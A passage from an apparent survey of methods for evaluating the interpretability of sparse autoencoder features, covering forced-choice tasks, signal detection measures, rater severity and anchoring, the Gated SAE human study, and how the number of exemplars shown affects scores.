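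With natural reference images, people scored about 80% on all the models. Both studies took the two test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activations to make the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues wanted to estimate the most that reference images could help. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. A person who scores 80% on the extremes may therefore have little idea how the unit responds to an ordinary picture.

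### Two tasks for a language model

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly describe two tasks with two options each. A language model did the tasks instead of human participants, and the published comparisons used Claude 3 Haiku.

The contrastive evaluation grew out of a practical problem with how researchers find features. They often look for a feature that represents a concept by comparing two prompts, one with the concept and one without, and listing the features active on only one of them. Features found this way often don't match their apparent meaning. For example, a feature that seems to represent flowers may fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

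To measure how often this happens, the team listed concepts such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and unbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, a language model wrote one sentence that involved it and a second, as similar as possible, that did not. An invented pair for "flowers" might be "She carried the roses in from the car" and "She carried the boxes in from the car". The judge then saw exemplars of a feature active on only one of the two sentences and had to say which one. If the exemplars are all about flowers but the feature fired on the sentence about boxes, the judge will probably choose the wrong sentence.

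The two sentences are nearly identical, so the judge can't choose between them by general subject, as it could if one were about roses and the other about tax law. But the design favours concepts that someone thought to put on the list. A feature that responds to something nobody would name enters the test only if it happens to be active on one sentence of a pair.

Anthropic scored the answers in two ways. The raw score is the share of right answers. The weighted score counts each answer in proportion to how strongly the feature fired on the sentence that activated it, as a fraction of the feature's highest activation in the training data. Suppose a feature fires at 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 of its maximum on four pairs, and the judge is right only on the first two. The raw score is 50%, which is no better than guessing, but the weighted score is much higher:

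(0.9 + 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8

The weighted score suits someone who plans to use the feature only when it is strongly active. It would mislead anyone who wants to know what the feature does across its whole range.

In the sort evaluation, the judge saw the strongest exemplars of two features, plus another passage, and had to say which feature the passage was more likely to activate. The test checks whether a feature's strongest exemplars predict its other activations, as they should if the feature is monosemantic, and whether similar features have different meanings. Dictionaries contain clusters of features that seem to represent the same concept but activate in different contexts, like the three base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found. A judge could easily tell any of those three from a feature for Arabic script but be unable to tell them from one another.

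The Anthropic team decided which versions of these scores to trust by checking whether they improved as the SAE training loss fell. This loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for too many active features, and earlier experiments had convinced the team that a lower loss meant better features. The check is a reasonable way to filter out noisy measures, but it makes the remaining scores less useful as independent evidence, because the team would have dropped a score that didn't track the loss even if it measured interpretability accurately.

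The team then compared six SAE designs. The newer designs scored better than the standard one and about the same as each other, and the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the small differences among them.

Paulo and Belrose tried a version of the two-alternative task that uses a small embedding model instead of a person or a large language model. The embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its content. These numbers are used to measure whether a new activating passage is closer to known activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether a new non-activating passage is closer to the non-activating ones. Most scores were not far above chance. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model did not account for the marks around the activating tokens and so compared the passages as wholes. The method is fast, but it would underrate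 any feature whose meaning depends on one marked word.

### Correcting for guesses

The main human results so far are 65% with five options and 82% and 92% with two. To compare them, researchers need to account for the different chance levels. The correction for guessing introduced earlier does this by treating every answer as either known or guessed:

k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the accuracy, g is the chance level and k is the share of trials on which people knew the answer. For the three results, this gives:

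- Intruder among five passages: (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.56
- Two images, synthetic references: (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64
- Two images, natural references: (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84

On this scale, the result for SAE features is somewhat below the result for synthetic images and far below the result for natural ones.

The correction is standard in food and drink research that tests whether people can taste a difference. But Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, considers the idea behind it almost always unreasonable, because people are rarely either certain or clueless. Suppose a rater can always rule out three of the five passages but has to guess between the other two. The rater gets 50% right, and the formula gives a k of 0.375, as if they had known the answer on three trials in eight and guessed among all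 five passages on the rest, though they did neither on any trial.

### Measuring evidence instead

Signal detection theory treats knowledge as a matter of degree. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that each thing a person looks at produces some amount of evidence that the signal is present. The amount varies even when the person looks at the same thing again, but it is higher on average when the signal is present. For a feature, the signal would be whatever property activates it, and the evidence would be how strongly an input seems to have that property.

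The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in units of the standard deviation of the evidence:

d′ = (average with signal − average without signal) / standard deviation

A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds of input apart. At a d′ of 1, the averages are one standard deviation apart, so the two kinds still overlap a good deal.

In a two-alternative task, the best strategy is to choose the input with more evidence. The choice is right whenever the activating input comes out ahead, so what matters is the difference between the two amounts. That difference averages d′, and because both amounts vary, its standard deviation is √2. If the variation follows a normal curve, the accuracy is

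p = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Turning the formula round gives

d′ = √2 · z(p)

where z is the inverse of Φ. For the image task, 82% correct gives √2 × 0.915 = 1.29, and 92% gives √2 × 1.405 = 1.99.

Researchers can also compare two-alternative accuracy with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which automated evaluations often report. Suppose a judge sees one input at a time and says whether it activates the feature. A stricter judge wrongly accepts fewer inputs but misses more activating ones, and AUROC summarizes performance across all degrees of strictness. Landy shows that in theory it equals the same judge's accuracy in a two-alternative task. An AUROC of 0.82 is therefore comparable to 82% accuracy from two options, provided the inputs are equally difficult.

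With more than two options, a person looking for a particular signal is right only when the signal seems stronger in the target than in every other option. No simple formula converts percent correct to d′ in this case, but Hacker and Ratcliff (1979) calculated the values in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*. With five options, 65% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1.49. That puts the intruder result above the result for synthetic images, reversing the order that the guessing correction gave. But the table is for people who know which signal to look for, and people searching for an intruder don't know this.

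### Why the odd one out is harder to find

Researchers who study taste noticed long ago that people are better at picking the sweetest of three drinks than at picking the odd one out from the same three drinks. Some people seemed unable to detect a difference when asked for the odd one out, but able to when asked for the sweetest. This is known as Gridgeman's paradox.

The explanation is that people use their sensations differently in the two tasks. Suppose two of the drinks contain the same small amount of sugar and the third contains a little more. Taste varies from sip to sip, so on one trial the two weaker drinks might seem to have a sweetness of 1 and 3, and the stronger one a sweetness of 4. A person asked for the sweetest drink picks the 4 and is right. With the same sensations, a person asked for the odd one out wrongly picks the 1, because 3 and 4 are closer together.

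Chance can also help people find the odd one out, since the stronger drink might happen to taste weakest and stand apart for that reason. But this is less common, so on average people do worse at finding the odd one out than at finding the strongest. Christensen's formulas predict that at a d′ of 1, people should be right 63% of the time when they look for the strongest of three drinks, but only 42% of the time when they look for the odd one. Guessing gives 33% in both tasks, so the scores still differ widely after correction for guessing, at 0.45 and 0.13.

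Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation with smells. Eighteen employees of a poultry research institute sniffed sets of three paper strips dipped in an odorant, two at the same concentration and the third at a different one. On separate occasions, they had to find the odd strip, the strongest strip or the weakest strip. With the most dilute odorant, they found the odd strip on 54% of trials in one group and 57% in the other. They found the strongest strip on 80% of trials and the weakest on 91%.

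Frijters then converted every accuracy to d′ with the formula for its task. Across all the concentrations, d′ rose with the difference in concentration at much the same rate whichever question people answered, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Everyone did the odd-one-out sessions first, so practice could have helped with the later ones. But practice should have raised d′ as well as accuracy, and d′ was not noticeably higher in the later sessions.

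A later paper, *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice*, found the same pattern with preferences. Earlier results had suggested that people are more sensitive to a difference when they choose the sample they prefer than when they look for the odd one out. When the experimenters gave the preference task the same decision structure as the odd-one-out task, this advantage disappeared.

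People would not do just as well at finding the odd drink if they were told only that it differed in sweetness. They would still have to compare distances, because they would not know whether the odd drink was more or less sweet than the others.

For tasks with more options, researchers can look up d′ in Craven's (1992) *A table of d′ for M-alternative odd-man-out forced-choice procedures*, which covers 3 to 32 alternatives. The d′ for a given percentage correct depends on how people decide. *Optimal decision rules for the oddity task* (Versfeld, Dai and Green, 1994) derives one best strategy for when the amounts of evidence from the options are independent and another for when they rise and fall together. One plausible strategy is to pick the passage furthest from the average of the others. A rough calculation gives a d′ of about 2.3 for someone who does this and is right 65% of the time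 with five options.

| Task | Accuracy | Guessing correction | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder among five passages | 65% | 0.56 | 1.49 if people know what to look for, about 2.3 if they compare distances |
| Two images, synthetic references | 82% | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Two images, natural references | 92% | 0.84 | 1.99 |

The intruder result therefore ranks lowest, middle or highest of the three, depending on how we assume people reached their answers.

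The true value for the intruder task is probably between 1.49 and 2.3. In Frijters's experiment, the odd strip could be stronger or weaker than the other two, whereas an intruder among exemplars is always the passage that lacks the property. Once a rater has worked out that the other passages are all about weekdays, for example, they can look for the passage least related to weekdays instead of comparing distances. However, they first have to work out the property from a set that includes the intruder, and neither formula accounts for that difficulty. Smell and taste tests mostly concern one quality that varies in strength, but passages can differ in many ways.

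### Averages, perfect scores and favourite positions

Converting an average accuracy to d′ is also misleading when accuracy varies a lot between features. Suppose people score 95% on half of the features and 55% on the other half in a two-alternative task. Their average accuracy of 75% converts to a d′ of 0.95, but the d′ values for the two halves are 2.33 and 0.18, which average 1.25. The d′ values in the table above come from average accuracies, so they are useful for roughly comparing tasks but not for estimating the d′ of a typical feature. It would be better to convert each feature's score first and then average.

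That method converts a perfect score to an infinite d′. Landy describes a common fix for the equivalent problem in yes-or-no tasks, which is to add half a trial to both the right and the wrong answers. Twenty out of twenty then becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%, and the two-alternative formula gives a d′ of about 2.8. Ten out of ten, with the same fix, gives only about 2.4. A feature's d′ would therefore depend on its number of trials, even if people never made a mistake.

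People may also favour certain positions, whatever is in them. Frijters included sets of three identical strips. When the employees had to name the odd one, they chose the first 47 times, the last 35 times and the middle one 26 times. He attributes this to the nose adapting to a smell, which would not affect someone reading passages. But Landy notes that people often favour one position in two-alternative tasks too. If researchers put the right answer in each position equally often, this bias can't make a feature look better than it is, although it will still lead people to give fewer right answers when they are unsure.

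### Accuracy depends on the wrong option too

None of these conversions adjusts for how similar the wrong option is to the right one. With the feature for "the" in mathematical prose, replacing the dough sentence with one about primes changed which raters could find the intruder, so accuracy depends on both the feature and the wrong options. When Paulo and Belrose used intruders that activated the same feature at a different strength, a language model found them at most 51% of the time. Using the same rule to choose wrong options for every feature helps but doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Chang and colleagues chose intruders the same way for all their topic models, yet they suspect that the correlated topic model may have scored badly partly because some of its intruders came from closely related topics. A large SAE dictionary with clusters of similar features could have the same problem,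 because an intruder is chosen for activating another feature, which may be in the same cluster as the one being tested.

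## Anchoring, leniency and differences between raters

A coherence rating depends on who gives it, although, unlike a forced-choice task, it has no wrong options that could make it easier or harder. One person's 4 may be another person's 2, and the same person may score differently at the end of a long session. Examiners faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) reports that people had by then been studying raters' habits for about three-quarters of a century.

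### Habits that move a rating

Lenient raters tend to score everything higher than other raters do, and severe raters tend to score everything lower. Eckes (2017) writes in *Rater effects* that researchers generally consider leniency and severity the most widespread and damaging rater habit.

A rater with central tendency stays near the middle of the scale. If the options are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", this rater answers "Maybe" to nearly everything. Their average score can look normal, so comparing averages won't reveal the problem. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for software that analyses ratings, suggests looking for raters whose ratings are too predictable.

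Halo occurs when a general impression affects scores on items that should be judged separately. With the 14-point rubric from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater pleased at finding a clear interpretation may score the output effects too generously, which would hide the differences that separate items are meant to record. Halo is hard to prove because a good feature may really be good in every respect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined language models that mark essays. Its planned comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but a second check, which compared models and people on the same marking scheme, found no credible excess.

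Anchoring is the influence of earlier items, examples or labels on later ratings. For example, a mediocre feature may look good after ten incoherent ones. Drift is a gradual change in ratings over a session or a project, for instance because the rater gets better at the task or gets tired. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested a statistical method for detecting such changes in simulated ratings. It had a better than even chance of detecting practice or fatigue effects only when they were very large. A study that finds no fatigue may therefore have missed it.

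### A model of one rating

The many-facet Rasch model is a standard way to separate the quality of the thing rated from the habits of the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to compare how people and language models rate hateful comments. Applied to features, it is:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares the probability of a score of k with the probability of the score just below it. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at 1 the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely. The terms on the right are:

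- θ, the quality of the feature
- δ, the difficulty of the rubric item, which is higher for items on which it is hard to score well
- α, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k

Suppose a rater answers one question with "No" (0), "Maybe" (1) or "Yes" (2). Let δ be 0 and the two thresholds −1 and 1. If a rater with a severity of 1 looks at a feature with a quality of 1, the log-odds are

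Maybe against No: 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1

Yes against Maybe: 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1

"Maybe" is then 2.7 times as likely as either other answer. The probabilities are 21% for "No", 58% for "Maybe" and 21% for "Yes", and the average score is 1.0.

Quality and severity are on the same scale, so one unit of severity cancels one unit of quality. A severe rater scoring a good feature therefore gives the same ratings as a lenient rater scoring a worse one. If each feature has only one rater, no statistical method can separate rater severity from feature quality without further assumptions.

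The model assumes that a rater is equally severe with everything and that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, drop both assumptions. They also allow for anchoring, by letting a rating depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. A simplified version adds one term:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − c·θ(previous) − τₖ

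If c is positive, a good feature makes the rater harsher on the next one, and if c is negative, it makes the rater more lenient. Each rater has their own c, so the same features in the same order may affect two raters in opposite ways.

### How two raters can reverse a comparison

Suppose a team wants to compare two sets of features. Set A has a quality of 1 and set B a quality of 0. The team has a lenient rater (severity −1) and a severe one (severity 1). With the thresholds above, the model predicts these average scores:

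| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Severe rater | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Both raters score A higher. But if the team saves time by giving A to the severe rater and B to the lenient one, B scores higher, 1.4 to 1.0. Rating more features, even a thousand per set, would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

The order reverses whenever the severe rater's set is better by less than the difference in severity between the raters. Here the sets differ by one unit and the raters' severity differs by two. When two SAE designs are nearly equal, a small difference in severity is enough to reverse their order.

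The size of these differences in practice seems to depend a lot on training. In one collection of essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, two trained people differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, while the spread among language models was 15% to 33%. The invented raters above are an extreme case, differing by 35% to 40% of the range, but two people who have never discussed what "interpretable" means could well be closer to the models than to the trained people.

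### The Gated SAE study

The obvious solution is to have every rater judge both sets. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to compare a standard SAE with a Gated SAE, which separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is.

Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The SAEs came from several layers and from three sites in each layer, namely the attention block's outputs, the outputs of the MLP block (the part made up of neurons) and the residual stream, which carries information from one layer to the next. For each combination of layer and site, every rater judged one feature from a standard SAE and one from a Gated SAE, except one Gemma rater, who judged two of each.

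The raters saw the features in random order and didn't know which SAE, layer or site each one came from. Because of a debugging problem, though, they rated the Gemma attention features separately and so knew the site of those features. This probably did little harm, since they still didn't know which features came from Gated SAEs.

For each feature, the rater decided whether its behaviour had an explanation, particularly on its strongest examples, and wrote down any explanation they found. They also answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked if the feature was interpretable, which the team scored as 2, 1 and 0. The team then paired each Gated feature with a standard feature from the same model, layer and site that the same rater had judged, giving 171 pairs.

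Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.060. A two-sided test, which also allows for their being less interpretable, would have roughly doubled the p-value. The results were inconclusive for each model alone, with p = 0.15 for Pythia and p = 0.13 for Gemma. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones but not definitely better.

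An average difference of 0.13 is small. It is what we would see if Gated features scored one step higher in 13 pairs out of 100 and the rest were ties. It also didn't come evenly from the three sites:

| Site | Mean difference | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | 0.59 |

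Almost all of the advantage comes from the MLP outputs. The MLP result would remain significant after correcting for testing three sites, but the evidence that the sites differ is weak (p = 0.047), so it would be good to replicate that difference in new data.

### What pairing removes and what it leaves

If a rater is severe, both features in a pair score lower and the difference between them stays roughly the same. The study's data are consistent with this. With both models pooled, the raters' raw answers differed significantly (p = 0.01), but the differences they gave between Gated and standard features did not (p = 0.71). The raw answers may have differed partly because some raters saw a larger share of Pythia features than others. Pairing also removes the effect of some models, layers or sites being easier to interpret than others.

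Pairing doesn't help when raters disagree about which design is better. There was weak evidence of such disagreement on Pythia, where the differences between designs varied by rater (p = 0.05). The team ran many such tests, so one result at that level could easily be chance.

A rater's severity can also change the size of the difference between two sets of scores. In the invented example, the lenient rater separated the two sets by 0.3 points and the severe rater by 0.4, because the lenient rater's scores were close to the top of the scale. If everyone on a team is very lenient, two designs can look equal because both get "Yes" most of the time.

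The two features in a pair are also different features, drawn at random. One may be a feature for weekdays and the other something obscure, so each comparison depends partly on chance, and only more pairs can reduce that. Anchoring still adds noise, but the random order makes it about as likely to help one design as the other.

In the later JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not analyse pairs, but every rater again judged a feature from every SAE, so the same mix of severe and lenient raters judged all three designs.

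If a study reports only the share of features its raters found interpretable, the raters' severity can't cancel out as it could in a comparison. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors looked at 30 random features from each SAE and decided together which had a clear explanation. They described their standard as a "relatively high bar" and expected to have made mistakes in both directions. A pair with a lower bar would have reported a higher percentage for the same features. Because they decided together, we can't tell how much their judgments would have differed if they had worked alone.

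*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the source of the 0 to 100 ratings described earlier, acknowledges that the choice of annotators influenced its results and that a random sample of people would probably have varied more. *Towards Monosemanticity* used a single rater, so its results can't show differences between raters.

### Evidence of anchoring from stories and words

The Gated study ran a few tests of these habits in ratings of network features. There seem to be no other such tests, and none that measure anchoring on features. The best evidence comes from people who rated text.

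In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked people to rate short stories from 1 to 5. Humans wrote half of the stories and GPT-2 wrote the other half from the same 200 prompts. Some Mechanical Turk workers saw only one kind of story, while others saw both side by side. Three English teachers rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later.

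| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind only | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges come from repeating the human-story task on three days with different workers. On some days, workers who saw only human stories rated them about as highly as workers who saw only GPT-2 stories rated those. When workers could see both kinds, the relevance rating for the same GPT-2 stories fell from 3.44 to 2.70. Different workers did each version, so some of the drop could be due to who took part, but the ratings of human stories varied by only 0.25 from day to day.

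Karpinska and colleagues suspect that people who see only incoherent text become more generous towards it. If feature raters do the same, a person who rates only neurons will spread their ratings over the whole scale, and so will a person who rates only SAE features. Comparing average ratings from different papers would then tell us little.

The teachers told the two kinds of story apart without seeing them together, so experience helps. But they reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and having to adjust it when they got to the GPT-2 stories. In the Gated study, a rater judged 30 Pythia features. Those raters were experts who may have already settled on a standard, but new raters could spend half of such a session settling on one.

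Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 ratings on which they had disagreed most. Before the discussion, they rated the stories again, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier score. After the discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. The remaining disagreements were due to differences in how strict the teachers were.

People's standards shift even when the material is much simpler. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale. When the same person rated the same term twice, the score changed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes were more common when more time had passed between the ratings. Rating how positive "good" is must surely be easier than rating how coherent a feature is, so feature raters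 are unlikely to be more consistent.

### Agreement between raters is not enough

Researchers often respond to such worries by reporting that their raters agreed. In a study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers independently judged 40 interpretations as pass or fail and agreed on 92.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.826.

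This good agreement makes it unlikely that the two raters differed much in severity, at least around the pass mark. But both were experienced in SAE research and could share blind spots. Eckes warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. For example, two people who both overlook grammar will agree that a feature for plural nouns is incoherent.

Raters can also agree closely on a scale that doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models agreed well on whether a comment called for violence, yet the thresholds for that item were out of order. In the model above, this would be like setting the threshold for "Maybe" higher than the one for "Yes", so that "Maybe" would never be the most likely answer for any feature. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring steps. Several five-step items on the hate-speech scale had already been reduced to two steps for this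 reason.

### Fixed points on the scale

If ratings depend on what else a rater has seen, researchers can at least show every rater the same items. One way is to mix in items known to be bad. For features, a team could take exemplars from five unrelated features and present them as one feature. A rater who calls that set coherent is either very lenient or not reading the exemplars. Researchers have similarly planted synthetic bad topics among real ones.

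Bad items also show where the bottom of the scale is. In the automated half of the JumpReLU study, a language model explained features and then predicted their activations. Features from an SAE with random weights scored much worse than features from trained SAEs, but still clearly above zero. The human raters saw only features from trained SAEs, so we don't know how often they would have said "Yes" to a random one.

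Known-bad items also act as anchors. Karpinska's workers rated GPT-2's stories lower once they had good stories to compare them with, and many nonsense features might similarly lead raters to score mediocre ones higher. Ratings from two studies with different proportions of bad items may therefore not be comparable.

Sachdeva and Boudol went further and used reference items to measure severity. (Statisticians also call this "anchoring", meaning that part of a model is fixed at known values.) They took 70 comments that more than 200 people each had rated, fixed the quality of each comment at the value estimated from those ratings, and calculated how severe each language model was by comparison. Interpretability researchers could do the same by having every new rater score a shared set of features. They could then correct for a rater's severity even if that rater judged only one of the feature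 sets being compared. None of the feature studies described here had such a shared set.

Another remedy is to give worked examples for the points of the scale. In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a study of text generation, raters first read descriptions of text at different levels of each criterion, and examples that met or failed the criteria. This was uncommon. Karpinska and colleagues found 24 papers that rated generated text on a five-point scale, and 19 of them labelled only the two ends.

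Worked examples probably bring raters closer together, but they don't make individual raters consistent. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave example words for both ends and the middle of their scale, and people still changed 37% of their repeated ratings. The choice of examples also affects the scores, because a team that illustrates "5" with a fairly ordinary feature will get a lot of 5s.

### Asking which feature is better

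Severity has nothing to act on if the rater compares features instead of scoring them. Comparing every possible pair takes too long, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested a shortcut called best–worst scaling. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best of A, B, C and D, and D is the worst, then five of the six pairwise comparisons are known and only B against C is open. An item's score is

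score = (share of sets where it was best) − (share of sets where it was worst)

An item that appears in eight sets and is best in five and worst in one scores 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

The team collected the same number of answers with this method as with the nine-point scale. They then split each set of answers at random into two halves and checked whether the halves ranked the 3,207 terms in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. That gap is small, but best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The gap was much wider for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

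The saving would be smaller for features, because a set of four words takes a moment to read, whereas four features with 20 exemplars each make 80 passages. The scores are also purely relative. If all four features are incoherent, one of them is still the best, so the method can rank SAE designs but can't measure what share of their features a person can understand.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) used the simplest version, a choice between two features. Mechanical Turk workers saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one feature or neuron, and answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The study used 71 workers and 1,000 questions, with three workers answering each question and the majority deciding the result.

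The aim was to check an automatic monosemanticity score. The score uses a separate image model to measure how similar images are to each other, and it gives more weight to pairs of images that both activate the feature strongly. Overall, people chose the feature with the higher score 79.0% of the time. When the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, the figure was 55.7%, barely above a coin toss. It rose steadily to 93.5% for gaps of 0.8 to 0.9. (The appendix gives 100% for the widest gaps.)

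The workers' standards for "focused" didn't matter, because each worker applied the same standard to both grids. But the question has no right answer apart from people's opinions, so this is a comparison of ratings, not a forced-choice task in the sense used here. The workers also judged how alike the images were, which is what the score measures, so their agreement with it concerns coherence more than monosemanticity. The low agreement on close pairs is also a practical problem, because the comparisons researchers care about, such as between two recent SAE designs, are often close.

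### What forced choice leaves in place

Researchers sometimes prefer forced-choice tasks because they remove some rater biases, including leniency. In a two-alternative task, a lenient person may feel that both inputs fit the feature and a severe person that neither does, but both still have to choose the better fit. Leniency raises a rater's judgment of both inputs equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Central tendency also disappears because there is no middle option, and halo disappears because there is only one question.

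Raters in a forced-choice task can still prefer one position, which can lower a feature's score by several points even when the right answer is on each side equally often. Suppose a person who would get 82% right in a two-alternative task without any bias (a d′ of 1.29) leans towards the left option as if it had one extra unit of evidence. They will be right 95% of the time when the answer is on the left and 58% when it is on the right. Their average falls to 76%, although they understand the feature as well as before.

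Careless answers also remain a problem. Even with strict entry requirements, Karpinska and colleagues had to discard about 42% of ratings on average when they excluded workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. People can also be careless when a question has a right answer. *COMPASS* (2022) describes a test in which Ippolito and colleagues planted one check question among 11 in a task about filling gaps in stories. Mechanical Turk workers did little better than random guessing on the check question.

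This is enough to recreate the reversal from earlier. Suppose attentive people would score 90% on feature set A and 80% on set B in a two-alternative task. If the person who does set A guesses on 30% of the trials, the expected result is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

and B comes out ahead. The remedy is also the same, which is to have each person judge features from both sets. Forced choice does have an advantage here. Guessing can only pull a score towards chance level, whereas a careless rater who clicks "5" every time makes features look better than they are. Obvious check questions, like those in the large study of image models, also catch guessers more easily when every question has a right answer.

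A rater's knowledge affects scores in both formats. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that some studies needed English teachers or evaluators trained in person to tell machine-written text from human writing. Ordinary workers could not do this reliably, even though the task has a right answer. Similarly, someone who has never seen base64 may fail to find the intruder among strings of letters and digits, even though the feature is clear to a programmer. In terms of the model above, forced choice replaces the rater's severity with the rater's ability, and the score still depends on both the person and the feature.

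Finally, raters learn about a feature as they go. With four exemplars per trial, someone who does 20 odd-one-out trials on one feature may see 80 different exemplars, and their later answers draw on all of them. Mixing trials from different features, as Paulo and Belrose did, doesn't erase what raters have learned. The resulting accuracy averages early answers, based on as few as four exemplars, with later ones based on dozens. Comparing accuracy on the first few and last few trials for each feature would show how much this matters.

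## How many exemplars are shown, which ones, and with how much context

Someone who has seen 80 exemplars of a feature should understand it better than someone who has seen four. Part of the difference is simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature mostly responds to one concept, but a second, unrelated concept causes a share q of its activations. If researchers pick n exemplars at random from all the activations, the chance that at least one shows the second concept is

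1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because each exemplar misses the second concept with probability 1 − q, and all n have to miss it for the rater to see nothing wrong.

| Share of the second concept | 4 exemplars | 10 exemplars | 20 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 68% | 94% | 99.7% |

With four exemplars, a rater has about a one-in-three chance of seeing a concept that causes a tenth of the activations. If none of the four shows it, a careful rater would give the feature the top rating. Even if one does, the rater may dismiss it as noise. The chance of seeing the 10% concept at least twice is 5% with four exemplars, 26% with ten and 61% with 20.

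The formula can also estimate how common an unseen second concept could be. If 20 exemplars all fit one concept, a second concept could still have a share of up to about 14%, since a concept that common would be missing from about 5% of sets of 20. For four exemplars, the limit is 53%. Four matching exemplars are therefore weak evidence that a feature is monosemantic, however obvious the match.

### Two concepts in an odd-one-out task

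The number of exemplars affects forced-choice tasks differently. Suppose a feature fires equally often on weekday names and on Korean text, and each odd-one-out trial shows four random exemplars and an intruder unrelated to either concept. The rater knows nothing about the feature in advance, always groups passages correctly, and guesses when neither of two passages matches any other.

| The four exemplars | Probability | What the rater sees | Accuracy |
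|---|---|---|---|
| All show the same concept | 1/8 | A group of four and one lone passage | 100% |
| Three show one concept, one shows the other | 1/2 | A group of three and two lone passages | 50% |
| Two show each concept | 3/8 | Two pairs and one lone passage | 100% |

The expected accuracy is

1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1 = 75%

This is a calculation about an ideal rater, not an experimental result. Surprisingly, a feature split evenly between two concepts would score higher than the 65% average that Paulo and Belrose found for real features. A feature with a 90/10 split would score 85%.

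The same mixture lowers a rating much more. The rater sees both concepts in seven out of eight sets of four exemplars, and will then give a low score when asked how clearly the passages point to a single concept. Both results are accurate, since the feature is easy to predict and also responds to two things.

Showing more exemplars makes the results of the two formats differ even more. With ten exemplars per trial, an even mixture of two concepts yields only one exemplar of either concept just 2% of the time, so the ideal rater's odd-one-out accuracy rises to 99%, but a person rating the coherence of those ten exemplars would almost certainly see both concepts. For the 90/10 mixture, odd-one-out accuracy hardly changes (85% with four exemplars, 81% with ten and 86% with 20), but the chance that a person rating coherence sees the second concept rises from 34% with four exemplars to 88% with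 20.

The two-alternative task is even more lenient. With four reference exemplars, the ideal rater has to guess only when the new activating input shows a concept that none of the four showed, and guesses right half the time. Expected accuracy is 97% for both the even split and the 90/10 mixture.

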